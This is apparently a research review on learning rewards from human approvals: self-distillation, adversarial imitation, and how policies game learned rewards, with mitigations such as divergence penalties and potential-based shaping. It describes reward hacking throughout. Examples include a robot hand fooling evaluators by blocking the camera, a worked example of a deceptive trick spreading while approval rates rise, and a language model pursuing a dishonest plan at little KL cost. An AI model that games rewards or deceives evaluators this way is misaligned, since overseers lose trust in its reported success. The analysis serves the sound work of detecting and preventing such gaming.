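The teacher's advice also gets worse after a mistake. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how often a teacher could correctly complete a student's partial solution. When the student's full solution had ended in a wrong answer, the teacher's success rate fell markedly as it was given more of that solution. The paper proposes training on only the beginning of failed responses.

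Some of these failures can be fixed. Luo and colleagues prevented the collapse by keeping the student close to a reference model and mixing in other training text, which improved performance by 7.2% on average. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), ignoring responses that had hit the length limit helped. But distillation in that study mainly made the student answer correctly more often on mathematics problems it could already solve, and did not enable it to solve new ones.

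### The same model as teacher

Self-distillation needs no stronger model. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called SDPO, in which a model answers a question, receives feedback $f$, and then scores its original answer again with the feedback in its prompt. The reward for each token is

$$\log \pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

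In one example, the model writes a program to list the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this comment in the prompt, the model gives a lower probability to the part of the program that sets the end of the range, even though nobody marked where the mistake was. The only extra computation is one more scoring pass, which is much faster than writing an answer.

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that gives every token in an answer the same credit. On competitive programming problems, where the feedback included error messages, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many answers. It still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged SDPO's rewards into one number per answer, so the advantage comes partly from the richer feedback and partly from the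 token-level credit.

How well the method works depends on how well the model uses feedback. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. The teacher also has to change slowly. When it changed freely along with the student, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. A teacher frozen at the start gave 48.8%, and one held close to its starting point gave 50.6%.

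In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem in mathematics. When the teacher had seen a full solution, SDPO lowered one model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the student using fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", which a model uses to express doubt and reconsider. On a set of 100 problems, the model used about 183 such words per answer without help and 9 when it could see the solution, and a student that learns to imitate these more confident answers stops checking its work.

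They also fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers, which is close to training on an approved set. Its AIME score fell slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, when it had written the answers without help, but fell to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution in view. The second set of answers was also much shorter, so the lack of doubt in them may not explain the whole drop. A person who checked only for correctness would have approved both sets.

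### What a teacher knows that verdicts do not contain

The efficiency gains from on-policy distillation do not carry over to human verdicts, because a verdict contains at most one bit of information, however long the response is. In distillation, a teacher model uses what it learned in its own training to give a probability for every token, even in text that nobody has judged. A copy of the model fine-tuned on approved responses also gives a number for every token, but it has learned about people's verdicts only from those responses.

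In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the original model. Distillation took fewer than 10 steps and, by the lab's estimate, 50 to 100 times less compute. But this comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, the model produced by reinforcement learning, and someone who starts with only evaluations has to train that teacher first.

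A teacher's preferences may also differ from people's. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that imitating a teacher may be a proxy for the real goal. They suggest optimising a weighted sum of the actual reward and closeness to the teacher, much as LOGO combines a task reward with a demonstrator's guidance.

SDPO comes closer to learning from verdicts because it can work with only a pass or fail for each answer. In that case, it shows the teacher a successful answer that the model itself wrote to the same question. This version averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, against 66.6% for GRPO. A program can check the answers to these tasks, and Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether the method works for open-ended writing.

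People can also say what was wrong, which gives SDPO more information than a rejection does. *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) describes a similar method that could learn from a stream of user interactions. But the token rewards then depend on how the model interprets each comment. If a user writes "too long" about one rambling paragraph and the model applies the comment to the whole answer, the reward will also penalise the parts the user liked.

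## How can a policy game the reward?

The policy learns from a density ratio estimated from a limited number of fallible verdicts. Any mistake that makes useless behaviour look good lets the policy earn reward without doing what people want. The mistake can be in the estimated ratio, the cues the classifier uses, the way rewards add up over an attempt, or the verdicts themselves.

### Mistakes in the ratio

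A policy can exploit errors in the reward even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose a robot can reach 1,000 useless poses, each with a true log ratio of 0, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average estimate is about 0, but the highest is typically about 1.6, which is as much as the robot gets per step for having the cup at the shelf. Training favours high rewards, so the policy tends to find the overrated pose.

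Continually retraining the classifier can correct the reward for the overrated pose. If the robot starts to spend time in that pose and no approved attempt contains it, the next round of training lowers the pose's reward. Retraining doesn't correct the reward for an underrated pose, because the robot avoids it and collects no new data there.

The correction can also be temporary. Once the robot abandons the pose, the latest batch no longer contains it, and the classifier may start to overrate it again. *EvIL* (2024) keeps all past attempts in the classifier's training data to prevent this. It also averages the rewards from several classifiers to reduce the effect of any one classifier's mistake. But with old attempts in the data, the ratio compares the approved states with states from a mixture of past policies instead of the current one.

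If a density model is fitted to the expert's data only once, its errors are never corrected. Suppose the expert spends 0.1% of its time in some state but the model estimates 10%. A policy that matches the model spends 10% of its time there and receives a reward of zero everywhere, as if it had matched the expert. The estimated KL divergence is zero, but the true value is 0.37. The false peaks that trapped the simulated Ant robot of Kim, Jindal and colleagues were errors of this kind.

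*SR-Reward* (2025) learns a reward that is higher where the expert goes more often, and tests how it scores unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers corrupted expert trajectories and added up the reward each one would earn. The totals were significantly lower if training had included negative examples, made by adding a little random noise to the expert's states and actions. Without these examples, the network overrated states and actions unlike the expert's. The negative examples help mainly near the expert's data, because they differ only slightly from it. The test used fixed trajectories, so it shows that the reward could be exploited but not that a policy would learn to exploit it.

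In the VICE experiments by Fu and colleagues, policies ended further from their goals with a fixed classifier than with one that was continually retrained. Singh and colleagues argue that a fixed classifier is safe only if its negative examples cover the whole state space, which is rarely practical.

An expert model made by copying approved behaviour has a similar weakness. In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) reward an action by how much more likely it is under a copy of the expert than under a policy that chooses at random. In unfamiliar states, an ordinary network typically predicts actions at the edge of the allowed range, so the reward would favour those actions without good reason. They designed a network that returns to choosing at random in states far from its data, so the reward there is close to zero. The design achieves this only approximately,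 so they also suggest correcting the reward during training.

Some methods use the policy's own attempts to lower the reward in unfamiliar states. *PROGRESSOR* (2024) and *ProgAgent* (2026) both train a network to estimate progress from expert videos. *PROGRESSOR* then trains the network to predict less progress for the policy's attempts, while *ProgAgent* trains it to predict progress close to zero, with high uncertainty, for those attempts. *Rank2Reward* (2024) multiplies its progress score by a power of the density ratio $D/(1-D)$, so states that the policy visits often and the expert rarely visits get little reward. These penalties suit a policy that is still much worse than the expert. As the policy improves, the first two methods could also lower the reward for good behaviour just because the policy produced it.

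Retraining the classifier can correct flaws in the reward, but it also keeps changing the reward. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) shows a simulated humanoid that learned to walk in a particular style from a retrained classifier, then got worse after 16 million samples. NEAR instead learns a reward from noisy copies of the expert's data before policy training begins. It produced motions of comparable quality, but a reward learned in advance doesn't adapt if the policy finds a flaw in it.

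### Cues that have nothing to do with the task

A classifier only has to distinguish approved states from the policy's states, and it may do so using features that are easier to detect than the behaviour. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested this with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block. A second version added a green block and a blue block to the table, both irrelevant to the task.

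| Version of the task | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Red block only | about 165 | about 155 |
| Two irrelevant blocks added | about 30 | about 180 |

Each score is the number of steps, out of 200, for which the arm held the block up. GAIL's classifier had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration, so it could tell the arm's attempts from the demonstrations whatever the arm did, without needing to learn anything about lifting.

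Two further tests support this explanation. The classifier scored the demonstrations in its training data near 1, but scored 25 new human demonstrations of the same task below 0.5. GAIL also did much better when the arm's practice attempts started from the block positions in the demonstrations, which made the cue useless.

The problem gets worse as the policy improves. At first the robot behaves so differently from the expert that a classifier can use behaviour to tell them apart. Once their behaviour is similar, the classifier has only irrelevant cues left to use. The "early stopping" in the table addresses this by ending practice attempts before the arm has spent much time succeeding. TRAIL, the method that Żołna and colleagues propose, also takes the first ten frames of every attempt, in which nothing relevant has happened yet, and trains the classifier to do no better than chance on them.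 This works for cues visible from the start, such as lighting or the position of other objects, but it can't remove a misleading cue that appears only later.

A policy can game a reward only through a cue that the robot controls. The arm could not move the green and blue blocks back to where they lay in some demonstration, so its reward was uninformative and the policy could not game it. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), a robot's only reward is a video-language model's estimate of its progress. When the model's robot training videos contained no failures, policies found ways to look successful, such as hovering near the target object, copying the right pose or blocking the view of a failure. Such tricks may also be hard to detect because, as *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the critical interaction may take up only a small part of the image. That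 paper adds a separate check to make the reward more reliable.

Both kinds of cue could affect the cup robot. Suppose half of the 100 attempts took place in the morning, but by luck 15 of the 20 approved attempts did. Morning light then has a ratio of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, which adds log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 to the reward for every morning step. The robot can't change the time of day, so this only adds noise. But if the arm happened to cast a shadow on the shelf in half of all attempts and in 15 of the approved ones, the robot would learn to cast shadows to earn the same 0.41. Because the approved attempts are the robot's own, they avoid one cue that affected Żołna and colleagues' experiments, in which the gripper in the demonstrations was a different colour from the learner's.

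Later work looks for cues that stay reliable when the setting changes. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) compares the problem to telling cows from camels in photographs, where a classifier can rely on the background instead of the animal. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) tests a learned reward by training new policies on it in simulators with altered physics. A reward that depends on an accidental feature of the original setting is likely to fail this test. For human evaluations, the equivalent would be to collect approvals in different rooms, at different times and from several camera angles.

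### Attempts that end too early or too late

Even with accurate rewards, a policy can learn the wrong behavior if it controls when an attempt ends. Suppose every step has a reward of −0.5. A success that takes 20 steps totals −10, while giving up after one step totals −0.5. If the reward is instead +0.5 per step, the same success totals +10, while wandering for 200 steps totals +100.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, work through a case with two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The table gives the rewards from a perfect classifier, with natural logarithms. (The paper's figures of 0.3 and 0.477 use base 10.)

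| Step | Expert's share | Looping policy's share | GAIL's reward | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | −∞ |

With a discount factor of 0.99, GAIL's reward gives the looping policy 2.44 and the expert 1.78. GAIL's reward is never negative, so the policy can step back without a penalty and earn the reward for going from 1 to 2 a second time. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) makes the same point with an ideal classifier that gives $R$ for the expert's action and nothing for any other. An agent that alternated forever between the expert's action and a step back would collect about 50$R$, while a 20-step success would collect 18$R$.

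The log-ratio reward penalizes the step back, but it encourages the policy to end episodes early. Early in training, a classifier can easily distinguish the policy from the expert, so nearly every step has a negative reward. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly end episodes early instead of learning to imitate the expert. This supports Chirra and colleagues' explanation for the log-ratio reward's poor results on simplified Atari games.

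A policy can learn from the sign of the reward alone, without any information about the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a one-legged hopping robot with an untrained classifier that always output 0.5, so GAIL's reward was 0.69 at every step. The robot scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. An attempt ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward encourages it to stay upright. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is right.

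The same bias is harmful on tasks that reward speed. A simulated arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With GAIL's usual reward and 600 human demonstrations, the arm failed completely. Watson and colleagues found that their own reward was also unsuited to tasks with a goal because it was usually positive, so they subtracted its maximum value to make it negative.

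Choosing the reward's sign to suit the task requires knowing in advance whether long attempts are good. Kostrikov and colleagues instead treat the end of an attempt as a state that lasts forever, and use the classifier to set its reward. Suppose the expert finishes after 20 steps and the policy gives up after one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert spends 81.8% of its discounted time in the end state and the policy spends 99%. The log-ratio reward in that state is log(0.818/0.99), or −0.19 per step, which adds up to a discounted penalty of 18.9 for giving up after one step.

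With this change, the arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations. However, the published algorithm also uses the log-ratio reward instead of GAIL's, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the end state. The remedy is also incomplete for human verdicts, because the end state is the same however an attempt ended. If one attempt leaves the cup on the shelf and another leaves it on the floor, and both take 20 steps, they earn the same reward from the end state, so the rewards for earlier steps have to differ.

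### Approval of tricks

In the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues on learning from comparisons, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people watching preferred this trick, so even a perfect model of their preferences would have rewarded it. The researchers added thick lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

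If a trick wins approval, the log-ratio reward steers the policy toward it at every step, including the steps that set it up. Suppose 20% of all attempts win approval and the trick always fools the person. States that appear only in the trick then receive a reward of 1.61 per step, the highest possible in that batch. A genuine but difficult grasp that leads to approval 60% of the time receives 1.10.

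The trick doesn't have to be very convincing. Its reward is positive whenever it fools people more often than the average attempt wins approval.

| How often the trick fools people | Reward if 20% of attempts win approval | Reward if 80% do |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +1.61 | +0.22 |
| 50% | +0.92 | −0.47 |
| 25% | +0.22 | −1.16 |
| 10% | −0.69 | −2.08 |

A person who sees through a trick three times out of four still approves it 25% of the time. A robot that succeeds in only 20% of its attempts would therefore learn the trick, because it wins approval more often than attempting the task does. This makes the method most vulnerable to weak tricks early in training, when people may also be inclined to approve anything that looks like progress. Later, tricks must be more convincing to be rewarded, but a more skilled robot can also produce more convincing ones.

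### When the approved set refills itself

Replacing old approvals with new ones lets the policy improve on its first successes, as in the example of the two levers, but it can also make a trick more common. Suppose the robot tries a genuine placement in 99% of its attempts and a trick in 1%. The genuine placement succeeds and wins approval 60% of the time, while the trick wins approval 90% of the time without ever succeeding. If people judge a new batch each round and the policy matches the approved attempts exactly, the odds that the robot tries the trick grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, per round.

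| Round | Attempts that use the trick | Approval rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 60% | 59% |
| 6 | 10% | 63% | 54% |
| 12 | 57% | 77% | 26% |
| 20 | 97% | 89% | 2% |

The approval rate rises throughout, so training seems to be going well. If the approved set were fixed from the first batch, the trick's share would stop at 1.5%. Fixing the set limits the damage but also stops genuine improvement.

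The trick spreads through this loop only if people consistently approve it more often than the genuine placement. Random mistakes, like those in the tests of LOPE, don't create that advantage. If people wrongly approved the trick 60% of the time, and approved the genuine placement equally often, the trick's share would stay near 1%.

A policy can also get caught in a related loop without deceiving the evaluator, by locking in what it happened to do first. The policies that got stuck in the nearer region of Gangwani and colleagues' maze were imitating attempts with correct scores, so accurate evaluations alone don't prevent this.

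### Is a dense reward easier to game?

A dense reward gives credit for intermediate steps, so a policy can collect it without finishing the task. Fu and colleagues cite a textbook example in which a vacuum cleaner, rewarded for picking up dirt, dumps it out and picks it up again. The cup robot could exploit its reward in a similar way. The table uses the three rewards calculated at the start of the report (+1.61 at the shelf, +0.69 for carrying and −1.95 for an empty gripper), held fixed for one batch.

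| Attempt of 200 steps | Total reward | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the cup after 20 steps, carries it for 80, leaves it at the shelf for 100 | +177 | approved |
| Picks up the cup after 20 steps and holds it for 180 | +86 | rejected |
| Picks up the cup after 20 steps, carries it for 80 and drops it | −178 | rejected |

A robot earns more by trying to place the cup than by just holding it only if it succeeds at least 74% of the time. If the verdict were the only reward, any chance of success would make trying better than holding. As holding becomes more common, recalculating the ratio lowers the reward for carrying, so the policy can't exploit holding indefinitely, but doing so can delay learning.

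Dense rewards also require judging unfinished work. Zhang notes that a reward model for text often scores partial responses inaccurately because it learned only from complete ones. He proposes dividing the score of the complete response among its parts. On-policy distillation rewards every token, but the repetitive, overlong answers described earlier show that such a reward can go wrong even with a strong teacher.

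A policy can game sparse rewards too. The robot hand learned its trick from people's overall preferences alone. *GraftOOD* (2026) studies video generators that receive one score for each finished video. Training raised both that score and a second evaluator's score, but the videos lost some of their movement, which an automatic check by another evaluator would have missed.

A dense reward can teach tasks that a sparse one can't. Żołna and colleagues gave one agent the true success signal and the same demonstrations as TRAIL, and it solved only one of four tasks, lifting a block. TRAIL matched the human demonstrators on all four without the true signal. A flawed dense reward may therefore produce more genuine successes than an accurate sparse one. These results don't measure how much gaming each reward causes, because the sparse-reward agent mostly failed to learn.

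Dense rewards are also easier to inspect. In the attempt where the robot just holds the cup, a plot of the reward shows 180 steps at +0.69 while nothing moves, so a researcher can see at once which state is responsible, which they couldn't learn from a single approval. But for the hand in front of the camera, the plot would show high rewards exactly where a real grasp would earn them, so someone would have to look from another angle to catch the error.

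## What limits the gaming?

A divergence between two distributions can restrain a policy either as the training objective or as a penalty. The log-ratio reward uses it as the objective, which trains the policy to match the approved attempts. When added as a penalty to some other reward, it keeps the policy close to a reference policy whose behaviour people already know.

The two uses are closely related. If the approvals came from an older policy with state distribution $d_\beta$, Bayes' rule gives

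$$-D(d_\pi \,\|\, d_E) = \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\big[\log P_\beta(\text{approved} \mid s)\big] - D(d_\pi \,\|\, d_\beta) - \log P_\beta(\text{approved})$$

The last term is a constant, so matching a fixed approved set means maximising the average log probability of approval minus a KL penalty of weight 1 for diverging from the old policy.

This is why a fixed approved set limited the trick to 1.5% of attempts in the earlier example. With a penalty weight of 1, the trick's odds grow by a factor of only 1.5. With a weight of 0.1, the factor would be 1.5 to the tenth power, and the trick would make up 37% of attempts. Ten rounds of matching fresh approvals have the same effect, because each round moves the reference policy, so refreshing the approved set gradually removes the penalty.

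### A definition of reward hacking

Reward hacking is easier to recognise than to define. Laidlaw (2025) gives an example in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, where the boat in a racing game collects points by repeatedly crashing into a wall instead of finishing laps. A definition has to specify what makes a reward a reasonable proxy and how badly a policy must do before it counts as hacking.

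*Correlated Proxies* defines proxy rewards and reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

A high correlation between approval and real success does not prevent gaming. In the trick example, the correlation is 0.98 across the first batch of attempts, yet real success still collapses. The correlation is that high only because tricks are rare in the first batch.

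The paper's main theorem limits the damage. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's gain in average true reward over the reference policy and $\tilde\Delta$ its gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_\beta(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_\beta(s,a)}$$

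where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_\beta$ are the state-action distributions of the policy and the reference. The sum on the right is the chi-squared divergence.

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

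The table applies the theorem to two changes that both raise the approval rate. Each combination of method (genuine or trick) and outcome counts as one state.

| Change | Proxy gain | Penalty | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine placements succeed 70% of the time instead of 60% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| The trick spreads to 97% of attempts | 0.59 | 1.85 | −1.29 | −1.17 |

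A policy that maximised the proxy gain minus the penalty would make the first change but not the second. It wouldn't use the trick even slightly more often, because each extra percentage point adds 0.006 to the gain and 0.019 to the penalty.

Using the theorem requires an estimate of $r$, so someone has to check a sample of the reference policy's attempts more carefully than for the ordinary verdicts. The policy also has to stay within the states and actions that the reference policy sometimes visits. Even then, the guarantee may be of little use, since *Correlated Proxies* constructs tasks where a better policy exists but the lower bound never rises above zero.

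### Rare disasters

The usual RLHF penalty compares the policy's action choices with the reference policy's. *Correlated Proxies* recommends comparing state-action distributions instead, and gives an example from a simulation of diabetes treatment. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step makes almost the same choices as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that almost all penalties based only on action choices give no general guarantee about the true reward.

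It also argues for chi-squared over KL. Suppose a policy spends 0.1% of its time in a disastrous state that the expert visits one time in a million. That state adds 0.001 × log 1,000, or 0.0069, to the reverse KL, but about 1 to the chi-squared divergence. The next table sets this beside a harmless change. (The total KL in the first row is a little below 0.0069 because the other states contribute slightly negative terms.)

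| Change from the expert | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of time in a one-in-a-million state | 0.0059 | 1.00 |
| An ordinary state's share rises from 10% to 20% | 0.044 | 0.11 |

The KL divergence is seven times larger for the harmless change than for the disaster, whereas chi-squared is nine times larger for the disaster. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent the disaster would therefore also prevent most useful learning.

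The advantage of the chi-squared divergence depends on knowing how rare the state is. With 4,000 approved states, we can't distinguish a frequency of one in a million from one in 4,000. If we estimated one in 4,000, the divergence would be 0.002 instead of 1. The comparison therefore suits a reference policy that can generate plenty of data better than a small approved set.

*Correlated Proxies* tested the penalties in four realistic settings:

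- **Traffic:** a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers. The true reward is shorter commutes, and the proxy is average speed.
- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- **Glucose:** the policy gives insulin, and the proxy puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- **RLHF:** a language model trains on a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

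A classifier like the one for the log-ratio reward estimated the ratio between the policy's distribution and the reference policy's. The table shows each method's median true reward over five training runs, using its best penalty weight. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
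| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy hacked its proxy. In the traffic task, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. Every penalty prevented this kind of collapse, but how well the penalties worked also depended on what they compared. In the glucose task, penalties that compared actions gave no improvement over the reference policy, whereas penalties that compared states and actions closed about 85% of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward.

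The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. The differences are small, and in RLHF the gap of 0.13 is less than the spread between KL runs. When the researchers compared states alone, KL gave the best pandemic result, −10.24. They also chose the best weight for each method by its true reward, which nobody could do in practice. However, chi-squared worked over a wider range of weights.

In the pandemic figures, even the best result with a penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap, because a policy penalized for moving away from a mediocre reference can't become much better than it.

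### The KL penalty in language-model training

RLHF maximises the reward model's score $U$ minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{U/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose 1% of the original responses use a trick that the reward model scores one point too high, and all responses would otherwise get the same score. With $\lambda = 1$, the trick's share rises to 2.7%, and with $\lambda = 0.1$, it rises to 99.6%.

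No weight on the KL penalty is safe if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as its size grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the true value plus an error, and shows that with heavy-tailed errors some policies have an arbitrarily high score and almost no KL divergence from the original model, yet are no more useful than it.

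In the next example, a policy produces errors of size $t$ in a fraction $10/t$ of its responses, which raises its average score by 10 whatever $t$ is. The last two columns give the KL divergence under two assumptions about how often the original model made such errors.

| Size of error $t$ | Share of responses | KL if the original chance was $1/t^3$ | KL if it was $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
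| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

As errors become rarer and larger, the KL divergence needed to exploit them keeps shrinking with heavy tails (third column) but stays near 10 with light tails. Kwa and colleagues note that a KL penalty on state distributions has the same weakness. The chi-squared divergence works better here, at 100,000 for the first row and 100 million for the second. By the Cauchy-Schwarz step above, it limits the gain in score whenever the score has finite variance under the original model.

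They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of tens of thousands of random or generated texts looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average score. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out worse errors.

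Light tails guarantee a good result only if the errors are also independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. They cite a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which true performance began to fall once the KL divergence grew too large, and suggest that dependent errors explain the fall. They think the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF.

A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case of gaming. Approval is bounded, and the exact log-ratio reward is bounded above, though its estimate still needs a cap. But a bounded reward also hides how severe a failure is, since a rejection counts the same whether the robot chipped a cup or started a kitchen fire.

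How much the penalty restrains current language models is debatable. One view is that it mainly keeps the text natural and has little influence on its purpose. If the original model would start on a dishonest plan in 1% of responses, choosing that plan every time adds log 100, or 4.6, to the penalty for each response. The fluent text that carries out the plan adds nothing more, because the original model would have written the same text after such a start. Over 1,000 tokens, the penalty averages 0.0046 per token.

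On the opposing view, small updates do more to limit gaming, whether a KL penalty or a clipping rule enforces them. A model trained this way mostly repeats strategies that have already worked, so it is less likely to suddenly adopt a bizarre solution that nobody anticipated. This protects against unfamiliar behaviour, but it doesn't help with a trick the model already uses occasionally.

Some training runs now omit the KL penalty. In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a language model to make slide presentations with a KL weight of zero, relying on clipping alone. This worked for 200 steps on selected data. In a run of 1,000 steps on the full data, the policy drifted until its outputs collapsed into a few repeated patterns. Because the two runs used different data, the comparison doesn't show that a KL penalty would have prevented the collapse.

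### Rewarding progress instead of position

The cup robot could collect 0.69 per step just by holding the cup in the air. Potential-based shaping removes this incentive by rewarding changes of state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced the method. It gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the task's own reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

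for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the extra reward adds up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every attempt from the same starting state, so it can't change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that no other form of added reward preserves the best policy in every environment, although others can preserve it under further assumptions.

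The log ratio can serve as the potential. The table uses it this way for the three attempts that earned +177, +86 and −178 under the log-ratio reward, with $\gamma = 1$ to keep the sums simple.

| Attempt | Picking up | Reaching the shelf | Dropping | Ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cup at the shelf | +2.64 | +0.92 | 0 | −1.61 | 1.95 |
| Holds the cup until the end | +2.64 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 1.95 |
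| Drops the cup on the way | +2.64 | 0 | −2.64 | +1.95 | 1.95 |

The robot now earns nothing by holding the cup or by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. The three attempts differ only in the verdict, which is added to these totals. Without the "Ending" column, the robot that held the cup would finish 2.64 ahead of the one that dropped it, although people rejected both. Bahrpeyma warns that a learned potential won't be zero at the end of an attempt unless the designer makes it so.

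Shaping helps less than the log-ratio reward does. If an algorithm credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, the added terms sum to $-\Phi(s)$, whatever the action. This can make the signal less noisy, but the good grasp in attempt 37 still gets no credit of its own. Algorithms that estimate the value of each state benefit more. Bahrpeyma describes a proof that, for a simple algorithm that keeps a table of values, shaping is equivalent to starting the table at $\Phi$ instead of zero. That suggests using the chance of approval as the potential, since it is the value the algorithm estimates. It also stays between 0 and 1, so unlike the log ratio it needs no floor.

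The log ratio also changes as the policy learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the terms still cancel if each state keeps the potential it had when the policy visited it:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are the times of arrival in the two states. If carrying had a potential of 0.69 when the robot picked up the cup, the next step must subtract 0.69, even if a new estimate has since lowered it to 0.40. Subtracting 0.40 would leave the robot with 0.29 of unearned reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training.

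Bahrpeyma is more cautious about potentials that depend on the policy, as the log ratio does. The proof then applies to a larger problem whose state includes the learner, so it doesn't guarantee that the best policy for the original task is unchanged. A simple precaution is to hold the potential fixed for each batch of attempts. Each batch is then an ordinary shaping problem with the same best policy as the original task, but both potentials for any stored attempts from earlier batches must be recalculated with the current version. The proof also doesn't establish whether, or how quickly, a neural network will learn from a reward that keeps changing.

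Shaping has a serious drawback with human evaluations because the best policy still depends only on the evaluator's verdict. In the earlier example, the trick wins approval more often than a genuine placement, so the best policy under the shaped reward uses the trick in every attempt. Shaping prevents loitering but not deception, so it makes sense to combine it with a penalty for deviating from a reference policy.

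### Checks outside the reward

New verdicts on the policy's current behaviour correct mistakes in the estimated ratio, which is why VICE did better with a classifier that kept learning. If the evaluators keep making the same mistake, more verdicts won't correct it, and someone has to examine some approved attempts in a different way, such as from a second camera angle.

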